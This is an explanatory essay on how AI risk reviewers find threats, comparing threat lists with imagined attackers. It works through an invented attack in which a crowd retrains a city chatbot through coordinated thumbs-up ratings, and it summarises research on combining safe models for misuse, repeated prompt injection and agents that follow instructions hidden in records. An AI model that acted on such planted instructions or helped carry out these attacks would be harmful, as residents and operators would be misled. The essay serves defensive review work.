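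A larger limit, which more training can't fix, is that the catalogues omit attacks that nobody has tried or noticed. RAND (2024), a study of how to stop thieves from copying AI models, warns that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. Many state-backed intruders stay hidden for years. Besides routes with public evidence, RAND therefore included in its own list routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely in the near future, and a few secret ones that several experts vouched for.

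AI adds a further difficulty, because the people whose options change most with a new model often have no history of attacks. Suppose someone has wanted to break into a hospital's computers for years but has never tried because he lacked the skill. No catalogue mentions him, but if a new model supplies the skill, he becomes dangerous on the day of its release. A reviewer has to assess people like him by reasoning from their goals and resources.

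### Measuring the attacker

A reviewer can use RAND's five tiers to describe an attacker more precisely than "skilled". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and use them to plan how a company can protect its research secrets.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
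| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
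| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades |

All the quantities rise together from one tier to the next, and by definition each tier can do whatever the tiers below it can. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, but it is convenient because a company can choose a tier and buy protection to match. Attackers in a low tier are still dangerous. According to experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, even amateurs can exploit leaked passwords and badly configured systems, since these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

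Zhang's attacker profile has six attributes, which a reviewer grades separately, so it can describe an attacker who has money but little expertise, or the reverse. Each attribute also affects how testers should run an evaluation.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in AI | How hard testers push the model, from clever prompts to retraining it |
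| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field | Which steps testers supply as hints |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more | Number of sessions and division of labor |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large permanent facilities | Software and equipment available |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Money spent on the test |
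| Time horizon | Under a day | More than six months | Length of the test, including time to settle in |

Zhang based many of the boundaries between tiers on past attackers, so his method still depends partly on the historical record. The money tiers, for example, rest largely on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But a reviewer can still combine the tiers to describe an attacker with no historical precedent.

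### How the assumed attacker changes a test

Zhang works through two such combinations. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has less than $1,000, and is willing to spend one to six months. He already knows his subject, so a quiz on biology would show little about how much a model helps him. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps participants with real expertise to plan.

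The other is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, who want a payout within a week. They know AI tools well but not their target. The useful test for this group is whether the model speeds up their research on the target over several sessions in quick succession. A policy that described both adversaries as "moderately capable actors" would give testers no reason to run different tests.

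A test's budget can change its result considerably. Zhang cites UK AI Security Institute research in which models succeeded at cyberattacks more often when testers paid for more computation. A cheap test can therefore make a model look safe against attackers who would spend more than the tester did. Short tests have a similar flaw, because participants may spend the first hours learning an unfamiliar setup, while a patient attacker has months to do so.

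The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model succeeds at a break-in once in every hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% for a hobbyist who gives up after five tries, about 63% for a criminal who makes a hundred, and over 99% for 500 people who try once each. The tries may not be independent, though. If the model fails because it lacks some essential fact, it will fail for everyone. RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the odds rise when many attackers are likely to try.

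Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker's profile before they design the test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. Otherwise, a developer that sees a worrying success rate could decide it had meant to model a less capable attacker, such as a hobbyist.

### An invented example: 5,000 ratings

Suppose the city adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its chatbot. After 5,000 ratings, the software automatically adjusts the bot to give more answers like the ones users liked. To stop anyone from skewing the results with repeated ratings, it accepts at most 20 ratings a day from each account. This example is invented, including the prices.

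A conscientious reviewer with a threat list sends the bot her test prompts, one conversation at a time. It refuses to write hate speech, explain weapons or reveal who lives at number 12. She also tests the rating buttons, giving 20 ratings a day that favor rude answers. After two weeks and 280 ratings, the bot is as polite as before. Supplying all 5,000 ratings herself would take 250 days, and no one would delay a bin-collection bot for eight months to run that test, so the bot passes.

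Her colleague writes a persona non grata for a bored online crowd.

- Motivation: laughs.
- Goal: to make the bot send every resident to the mayor's phone line, and to post the screenshots.
- Skills and other assets: the ability to press a button, and 500 members with nothing to do this afternoon.
- Misuse case: a member notices that the bot sometimes ends an answer with the number of the mayor's office. He posts this on the crowd's forum. Everybody asks the bot about bins, gives a thumbs-up to answers with the number, and a thumbs-down to answers without it.

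The daily limit allows 500 people to submit 10,000 ratings a day between them. They need only half that number, which is ten button presses each, so they could finish within a lunch break if they all took part at once.

A crowd could outvote the residents, which a lone attacker probably couldn't do however patient he is. If residents send in 100 honest ratings a day, one person's 20 are a sixth of the total. The crowd at full strength would supply 99% of the ratings.

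Testing single conversations wouldn't reveal the attack even after it had succeeded. When a resident asks about recycling, the bot gives the right day and adds, in a friendly tone, that she can also call the mayor's office at a number that is correct. No single answer belongs to any harm category. The harm comes from the combined calls, which keep anyone else from getting through to the mayor's office.

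The colleague can now draw an attack tree. She begins with a lone prankster who has to pay for everything.

- Goal: the bot sends every resident to the mayor's phone line. Any one of three branches is enough, so the cheapest counts: **$1,300**.
  - Break into the city's server and change the bot's instructions: $30,000.
  - Bribe an employee of the company that runs the bot: $15,000.
  - Retrain the bot through ratings. This needs all three of the following steps, so their costs add up: $50 + $1,000 + $250 = $1,300.
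    - Find a kind of answer worth rewarding: $50 for an evening's work.
    - Get 500 accounts. Either way is enough, so the cheaper one counts: $1,000.
      - Buy them: $1,000.
      - Register them by hand: $2,000.
    - Submit 5,000 ratings: $250 in wages.

Ratings are already the cheapest route by a wide margin. The crowd's members use their own accounts and press the buttons for fun, so the $1,000 and $250 costs both fall to zero. The only remaining cost is $50 for the evening's work, which somebody has already done for free.

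The tree also shows which defenses would help. Cutting the limit from 20 ratings a day to five would make a lone attacker wait 1,000 days, but the crowd would need only two days. If an employee had to read a sample of the favored answers before each adjustment took effect, every attacker who used ratings would also have to get past that employee. Having free time or a forum wouldn't help much with that, provided the employee noticed how often the answers mentioned the mayor.

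Like the landlord's tenants, the crowd is hard to place on a scale of attackers. It has five times as many people as an operation in RAND's fourth tier and less money than an amateur in the first. On Zhang's scale it gets the lowest grade for five of the six attributes. The sixth, organizational capacity, is hard to grade because each tier combines a number of people with a type of structure. The crowd's five hundred people are enough for the top tier, but that tier also requires a central command and a formal way of passing on knowledge, and the crowd has only a forum. Zhang designed his scale for weapons and cyberattacks, where a crowd of amateurs is a less obvious worry. A tester who applied it to the chatbot anyway could easily conclude that such a weak attacker calls for only a short, cheap test with one participant, which the chatbot has already passed.

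The colleague finds the attack in this example because her persona describes more than one person. Had she written about one bored teenager with the same motive and goal, she would have divided 5,000 by 20, got 250 days, and moved on.

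## Why might a list miss a coordinated attack?

Even a careful review, like the one that passed the city's chatbot in the last example, could miss a coordinated attack for three reasons: it tests units that are too small, attackers choose where to strike, and developers mostly improve what they measure. These arguments have different weaknesses, and only some of them are about lists.

### One prompt, one account, one model

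Suppose a reviewer has 20 items to check, such as prompts, user accounts, or AI agents that will work together. Checking them one at a time takes 20 tests. Checking every pair takes 190 (20 × 19 ÷ 2), every group of three takes 1,140, and every group of two or more takes just over a million. So she checks each item only on its own, which can miss an attack that requires several of them together.

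If each test covers only a single item, any combination of items that pass individually will also pass, whatever the items do together. Each of the 500 people who retrained the city's bot with ratings would have passed an inspection of their own account, however careful the inspection was.

An adversary can also combine whole models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied an adversary with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that mostly doesn't. On one prohibited task, one pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. The strong model never produced anything that a harm benchmark would penalize. The gain varied a lot, though. Another weak model succeeded 25% of the time alone and only 31% in its best pairing. The models are also several generations old, and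 another AI model judged the results.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved the general point: agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. A proof that this can happen doesn't reveal how often it does. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured something close. They gave AI agents ordinary tasks in simulated apps and planted four hazards:

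- a message from someone with no authority to change the task
- an instruction hidden in a record
- a request to make changes in an app that the task didn't involve
- an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through

Lia and Roy Dipta ran 16 models with each hazard separately and then with all four at once. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% had appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, a figure they consider an upper bound. So testing one hazard at a time would have revealed at least four-fifths of the failures. The hazards often broke the same tasks, so together they lowered the average pass rate by 38.2 percentage points, less than the 67.3-point total of their separate effects.

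This result is more encouraging for one-at-a-time testing than the number of possible pairs and triples suggests. But nobody was attacking these agents, and the experiment tried only one of the eleven possible combinations of two or more of its four hazards. An attacker would look for the combination that works. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) holds that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. That may be too strong, but Lia and Roy Dipta's results don't contradict it, because each of their runs involved a single agent.

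The obvious remedy is to test the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a sandbox, configured as their owner will use them, and letting them interact over many rounds, because failures of this kind often take time to develop and spread. This takes much more work than sending prompts. There is also little research on the problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found only six cross-field papers on the idea that safe individuals may not make a safe collective, fewer than for any other theme.

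A list could cover coordinated attacks by including "many accounts acting together" as an entry, with a simulated crowd as its test. A reviewer who starts from the attacker can also miss such an attack by imagining only one amateur acting alone. Lists probably do encourage small-scale tests, though, because a batch of prompts with a pass mark is easy to put beside each entry.

### Attackers choose their route

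Suppose a list covers a share *c* of all attack routes, and an attacker tries *k* routes, picking each at random. Each route he tries is on the list with probability *c*, so all *k* are on it with probability *cᵏ*, and the chance that at least one is unlisted is 1 − *cᵏ*. If the list covers 95% of routes and he makes 50 tries, that chance is 92%. The list would have to cover 99.8% of routes to keep the chance below 10%.

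If only a fifth of unlisted routes work, each try succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, the same as in the earlier break-in example. Over 50 tries, the attacker has about a 39% chance of at least one success.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and real life departs from them in both directions.

- The safeguards block every listed route. This flatters the defender, because listing a route is easier than closing it.
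- Nobody catches the attacker or repairs anything between tries. This flatters the attacker. If the city bans him after three odd messages, he never reaches 50.
- He picks routes at random. A lazy attacker starts with the famous ones, which are on the list. A clever one starts with whatever the list leaves out.
- The tries are independent, so a failure reveals nothing about the next attempt.

The assumption that attempts are independent can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports test results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one setting, with the extra safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached that level after about eight,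 and 200 would have made success practically certain. A likely reason for the gap is that attacks on some targets almost never succeed. If they never succeed on a fifth of targets, the overall success rate cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts the attacker makes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns against putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated tries, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that success rises differently with the number of attempts depending on whether they are near-copies of one attack, independent variations or attacks that adapt.

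A crowd can make the 50 tries without any one account attracting attention, and only one member has to succeed, as long as that person tells the others. But if they all got the idea from the same forum post, they may all be repeating the same try.

The formula alone doesn't distinguish an attacker from bad luck, since fifty random faults would also have a 92% chance of including an unlisted one. Streetlights fail at random, so if a city's maintenance manual covers 95% of this year's faults, it will cover about 95% of next year's. But an attacker who finds a gap can use it again and tell others about it, so most later attacks may come through a gap that accounted for only a small part of the original total.

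Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender can best divide a limited budget among several sites. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is chance, but spread it to protect whichever site is most vulnerable when an opponent chooses where to attack.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a success with either would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one attack, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. B is more likely to succeed, so a conventional analysis would put the whole budget into guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether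 B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much in advance, the conventional answer is right.

Analysts disagree about how much of ordinary risk assessment this rules out. As Rios and Rios Insua recount, Ezell and colleagues defended traditional methods such as event trees for terrorism, and Cox and Brown objected that terrorists don't behave like random accidents. For AI reviews, the objection seems persuasive for an attacker who does research, and the research is not hard. Developers publish their safety frameworks, and MLCommons publishes its harm categories. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking and avoids the attacks at the top because the defender will be ready for them. (Publishing can also help, since evidence of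 good defenses may persuade him to stay at home.)

Average test scores have a related problem. Franco and Gershenson consider defining a safe agent as one that rarely does something dangerous on the inputs people are likely to send. They find this definition useful for ordinary customers but useless against a malicious actor, who will look for unlikely inputs. They suggest measuring how much effort it takes to construct a dangerous input, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. But the number of inputs to check grows exponentially with the amount of attacker effort the defender wants to rule out.

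### Developers improve what they measure

Developers train models and build filters against the categories they test, so protection in those categories should improve. Whether it also improves in untested categories is an empirical question, and car safety offers a cleaner experiment than AI does.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-testing body, introduced a test in which the front corner of a car on the driver's side hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good". IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when the institute crashed seven small SUVs with that rating on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for a "good". Another would have been rated "poor", with its structure caving in 13 inches further than on the driver's side.

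Seven cars is a small sample, and the steering wheel and pedals make cars slightly lopsided anyway. But a second check supports the explanation that carmakers had built for the test. In an older test with a wider area of impact, two of the SUVs did about equally well on both sides. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both. The institute began testing the passenger's side in small overlap crashes in 2017, and in a later round five of seven small SUVs earned a "good" rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Carmakers had left the passenger's side out of their earlier improvements, but nothing suggests that it had got worse.

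AI safety benchmarks mostly test for known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only risks defined in advance. Two were designed so that they could reveal entirely unforeseen behavior, one of them by having several agents interact. Models do improve on the risks that benchmarks measure. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

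The evidence on filters is mixed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, separate models that screen requests. The most accurate one overall judged 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 33.8% of prompts that Young had newly written. The model appears to have learned the benchmarks, but the new prompts may simply have been harder, since many of them disguised the request as research or business. There were also just 145 new prompts, and another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points.

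*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares guardrails across categories, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many violations a guardrail catches with how often its alarms are right. On rules for Instagram, the average score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. The study attributes such gaps to developers neglecting some risks. If so, neglecting misrepresentation is a problem for catching coordinated campaigns, which often need fake identities.

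There is also good evidence that safety work carries over to categories of harm it didn't cover. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) located the parameters (the numbers inside a model) that mattered most for one type of harmful answer, such as malware. When they set those parameters to zero, only about one in 100,000 of the total, the model also produced much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a filter that still recognized most unsafe prompts on topics left out of its training. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%.

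So the car comparison is incomplete. Strengthening one side of a car does little for the other, whereas a model that learns to refuse malware seems to learn something about harm in general. That should protect it against new requests that are recognizably harmful. It is less clear why it would help with the sixtieth report of a broken streetlight, which contains nothing recognizably harmful. Copyright may be a mild version of this problem, since a request for song lyrics doesn't much resemble a request for bomb instructions.

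### Listing what is safe instead

Security engineers have argued about lists of known threats for decades. Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the early firewalls, made the best-known case against them in his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, where he called the practice "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and by some estimates 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer, so he thought it absurd to track 75,000 viruses when he could list those 30 programs and block everything else.

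Ranum had tried this at work. A client with a banking website wanted to detect and divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed web address that the site used and divert all other requests, and he reported that the site had held up well. This method is attractive because it requires no foresight about attackers.

Ranum also anticipated the usual objection from executives, that their company's network was too complicated for anyone to know every program on it. He would ask how somebody could be chief technology officer without knowing what the technology was doing. Miessler, another security writer, liked the principle but thought Ranum was too idealistic.

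The executive's case is much stronger for a general-purpose model. Customers pay for the model because it can do things that nobody put on a list, and they can phrase any request in many ways. A question about poisonous mushrooms might come from a worried parent, a novelist or a poisoner, so a list of safe questions couldn't exclude the poisoner without also excluding the parent.

Franco and Gershenson prove that a finite list of forbidden programs will always omit some dangerous ones, because a programmer can create endless variants of any program by adding useless steps. A list of permitted tools fails if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. An agent using only approved tools can then run a forbidden program by giving it to the interpreter as data. Coding agents usually need an interpreter to be useful. These proofs only rule out perfect protection,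 and a list that omits some variants may still stop most attackers.

Ranum's method works better for actions than for conversation. An agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need access to the payroll, and its owner can withhold that access without predicting how someone might misuse it. The city's bot has a narrow enough purpose that the method can also apply to its conversations. If the city permits only questions about bins and permits and reports of broken streetlights, it excludes hate speech and weapons advice without having to list either.

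A list of permitted requests would also let the landlord's reports through. The bot is meant to take streetlight reports, so all sixty of his would be permitted. This list fails for the same reason as a list of forbidden requests, because the city would still be checking each report separately. To stop him, the city would have to describe a normal month of reports, which is much harder than listing permitted requests.

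### Lists of outcomes

Defenders of lists have a good answer to much of this. A list of outcomes doesn't need to include the routes to them if the safeguard acts on the outcome itself. Suppose the city adds a rule to the repair queue that no street gets a third visit in a month unless a supervisor approves it. To write this rule, the city only needs to foresee that a crew might go to the wrong place too often. The rule catches the landlord with his email accounts, the forty real tenants, the AI agent that opens sixty accounts, and an intruder who edits the queue directly, as long as he can't also edit the rule.

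In the earlier calculation, an attacker with 50 tries had a 39% chance of success. If a safeguard on the outcome independently stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise work, each try succeeds with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01. The attacker's chance then falls to about 5%, even though no routes have been added to the list.

An attacker's ability to choose something that isn't on the list is a much bigger problem for lists of techniques than for lists of harms. A catalogue like ATT&CK is useful against the methods it contains, but an attacker can switch to other methods more easily than he can give up the outcome he wants.

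Many harm lists don't get this benefit because their tests and safeguards check things that come long before the outcome. A filter that looks for suspicious requests, for example, is in effect using a list of phrasings. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that gets closer to the outcome by judging the model's answer instead of the user's request. In its experiments, models trained this way were at least as safe in every harm category and more helpful. Such a model is more likely to handle a new phrasing safely, since a harmful answer is harmful however the user asked for it. But the method still judges one answer at a time, and each of the bot's replies to the landlord is harmless.

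Safeguards on outcomes can also raise false alarms and miss attacks. After a storm, the supervisor will have to approve a lot of honest repairs, and a landlord who learns the rule can avoid review by keeping to two visits a month. Some outcomes, such as a swayed election, are hard to detect until it is too late to stop them. Someone also has to think of the outcome beforehand, and people reading a list easily overlook what it omits. Psychologists found this when they removed branches from fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail.

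The city can put a rule on its repair queue because it owns the queue, but the developer of the model behind the bot has never seen it. That developer also has thousands of other customers with queues, phone lines and elections of their own. Before release, it can test what the model writes and does in a sandbox, but many of the outcomes on its list will happen in systems it doesn't own.

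## Which approach finds more threats when they are compared?

Researchers have compared ways of finding threats in computer security, auditing and the analysis of mechanical faults. People who imagine an attacker sometimes find more threats than people who use a list, and sometimes fewer. People with a list can miss most of the items on it, but lists also improve some reviewers' work, including that of experts. None of these researchers set out to count coordinated attacks, so the results apply only indirectly to attacks that use crowds or fake accounts.

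### Three methods on two systems

The largest of these comparisons took place in 2015 and 2016 at the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Mead reports that more than 250 people took part, from beginners to working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the teams' answers with the types of threat that professionals had identified.

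| Method | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, with its six types of threat | 13 | Varied greatly between teams |
| Security Cards, the brainstorming deck | 23 | Found the most types of threat, but with substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non Grata, the imaginary attacker | 17 | Most narrowly focused, but most consistent |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. With some methods, no team found certain types of threat.

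The two methods that focus most on attackers had opposite results. The cards gave broad but erratic results, while personas gave narrow but reliable ones, possibly because a persona describes one person and the cards suggest many. If so, "start from the attacker" is incomplete advice, because the result depends on how many attackers the team imagines.

A city that wants its chatbot checked will hire one team. The range of threats found by all the teams together shows what a lucky team might notice, but the city also needs to know what a typical team would notice. The combined range also depends on the number of teams. If each team has a 10% chance of spotting a certain threat, the chance that at least one team spots it is 75% with 13 teams and 91% with 23. So if the lead of the Security Cards comes from adding up all the teams' findings, the ten extra teams may account for some of it. They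 can't account for all of it, since Persona non Grata had four more teams than STRIDE and still produced the narrowest range of threats.

STRIDE was probably at a disadvantage because the study looked at early design work, and Mead notes that STRIDE suits a slightly later stage, when engineers can draw a data flow diagram.

### Overlooking threats that are on the list

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many listed threats people miss. Over three years, 57 computer science master's students, in teams of about four, used STRIDE to analyze a newspaper publisher's online system. They had a catalogue of specific threats to go with STRIDE's six general types. Two security experts decided which catalogue entries applied and counted how many each team had found.

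The student teams all had the threat list in front of them. In the first two years, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, was 36%. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version of the system with more security built in, and average recall was 31%.

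Individual teams varied widely around the averages. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The better team had drawn the smallest diagram, which may have left it more time for each part, but it also reported the most incorrect threats. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team put in and the number of correct threats it reported, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. The students also didn't seem to realize how many threats they had missed.

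Teams that spent more hours did no better, which suggests that these misses were systematic, although this compares different teams rather than one team given more time. But when the researchers looked through the two categories with the most overlooked threats, they found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. Their impression was that the students had been overwhelmed by the number of entries in the catalogue, which has 20 for denial of service alone.

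An AI benchmark largely avoids this problem, because software sends every prompt however long the list is. The problem returns when people have to turn a list into scenarios, as the EU code of practice requires for each risk.

The students' work also offers some evidence for lists. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements for logins and permissions before they used STRIDE. All four neglected logins, although the instructions had asked about them. After using STRIDE, they wanted hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expired, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how customers could tell the real site from a scam. This was their second attempt at the problem, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but a prompt can help a team return to something obvious it skipped.

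The study had no group without STRIDE, so it can't show whether brainstorming would have done better or worse. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre that compared two methods based on brainstorming. In it, 63 students used both attack trees and misuse cases, which describe ways of abusing each of a system's functions. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess whether the threats were correct, so the longer lists weren't necessarily better.

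### Deciding what matters before looking for threats

A team short of time may care more about finding the threats that could do serious damage than about finding the most threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two methods on this point with security and engineering staff in the car industry. The system they analyzed was a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's onboard computers. One team of three used ordinary STRIDE, in which engineers find threats first and rank them afterward. A team of four used eSTRIDE, a "risk-first" variant in which engineers mark the most important assets on the diagram and then look only for threats to those.

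Each team had six hours. The STRIDE team reported 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team reported 13. But eight of the eSTRIDE team's threats were high-priority, including all four of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

The STRIDE team had written down 27 threats, but the researchers set aside 15 because the team had given neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness for them. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team worked out how somebody could get at the same data. Both teams tended to find high-priority threats while discussing the steps of an attack or looking for a weakness, which is some support for thinking through attack routes in detail.

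Both teams used forms of STRIDE and neither began with an attacker, so this comparison does not test adversary modeling. The teams differed in whether they decided what was important before or after they searched. With one team per method, the people may also have affected the results more than the procedure did. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, while one member of the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late on the last day, and that team stopped about an hour early. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to a second industrial case. The two methods again produced the same number of threats in a given time, and eSTRIDE again produced twice as many high-priority ones. That makes a fluke less likely, but the evidence still comes from very few teams.

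In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students analyze a home monitoring system. Some went through the system's diagram one part at a time, and others went through the interactions between parts. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many correct threats teams produced per hour or in the share of their threats that were correct, but the study couldn't show that the two versions were equivalent either.

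The overlap between the two car-industry teams' findings in the 2019 study gives a rough estimate of the total number of threats, which a reviewer normally can't know. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The STRIDE team's 12 threats are like the marked fish, and the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats, six of which the STRIDE team had also found, are like the second catch. If the STRIDE team found the same fraction, 6/13, of all the threats in the system, the total would be 12 ÷ (6/13) = 26. The teams found 19 different threats between them, so both would have missed about seven.

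This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. If some threats are obvious to everybody, the teams will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out threats that neither team's method could find. For example, two teams that both tested the city's chatbot one conversation at a time might find almost the same threats and conclude that there was little left to find, even though neither had considered the repair queue.

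### Branches missing from a diagram

People are also bad at judging how complete a list is. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed students a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

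Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to include the problems on the missing branches. The researchers calculated the expected increase from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share that belonged under "other" | Share they put there |
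|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest a somewhat bigger difference. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other", so the first group in the table should have added 39 percentage points but added about 6, or 16% of the missing amount. Mechanics who saw the full tree put 6% there, so mechanics who saw the shortened tree should have added 38 points but added 15.5, or 41%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the missing branches, though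 still biased.

The problem persisted even though the instructions warned the students that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". OpenAI's 2023 framework had a similar sentence about its own list of risks, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that such a sentence changes how people read the list. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If that carries over, a shorter list of risks might lead a release committee to think the whole product is safer.

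This is plausibly because people judge something to be common when examples come to mind easily, and seeing the remaining branches brings examples of them to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and found that this one, called availability, was the main one. Ambiguous categories add to the problem. A driver who has left the lights on might count that as a battery problem or as her own mistake, so when a branch is removed, some of its contents can end up under a neighboring branch. A reviewer with no entry for coordinated false reports could similarly file the landlord under "spam" and think she has dealt with him.

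The students in these experiments only made estimates. Nobody asked them to find the missing branches, and some might have managed it. But a release decision includes the same kind of estimate, because somebody has to judge how much risk remains after the reviewers have tested everything on the list.

### Fraud checklists and fraud stories

Auditing is closer to AI review than car repair is, because auditors look for fraud that someone is trying to hide. Auditors also have standard checklists of warning signs, so researchers can compare people who use one with people who don't.

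Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that had led to enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of the auditors had a standard checklist of risks. Some had a standard audit program (a ready-made set of procedures), while others designed their own. The researchers compared each auditor's planned procedures with a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved.

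Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, which suggests a worse diagnosis, since there was fraud. Auditors with the standard program planned less effective procedures and were no more willing to call in fraud specialists. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a specialist but did not plan better procedures themselves.

This is among the better evidence that a list can make experienced people worse at catching somebody who is hiding. But the case was fraudulent, so the result can't show whether auditors without a checklist were more perceptive or just more suspicious. If the company had been honest, the lower rating would have been the right one. A release team faces the same trade-off, because reviewers who are too quick to suspect an attack will delay many harmless chatbots.

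Alon and Dwyer (2010) found evidence in favor of lists in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*. They compared individuals with groups and gave some of each a decision aid listing fraud risk factors. The groups with the aid made better judgments, even though they relied on it less. The experiment concerned a later auditing standard that has auditors brainstorm about fraud. A list may therefore work better when a group discusses it than when one person fills it in, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that discussion made the difference.

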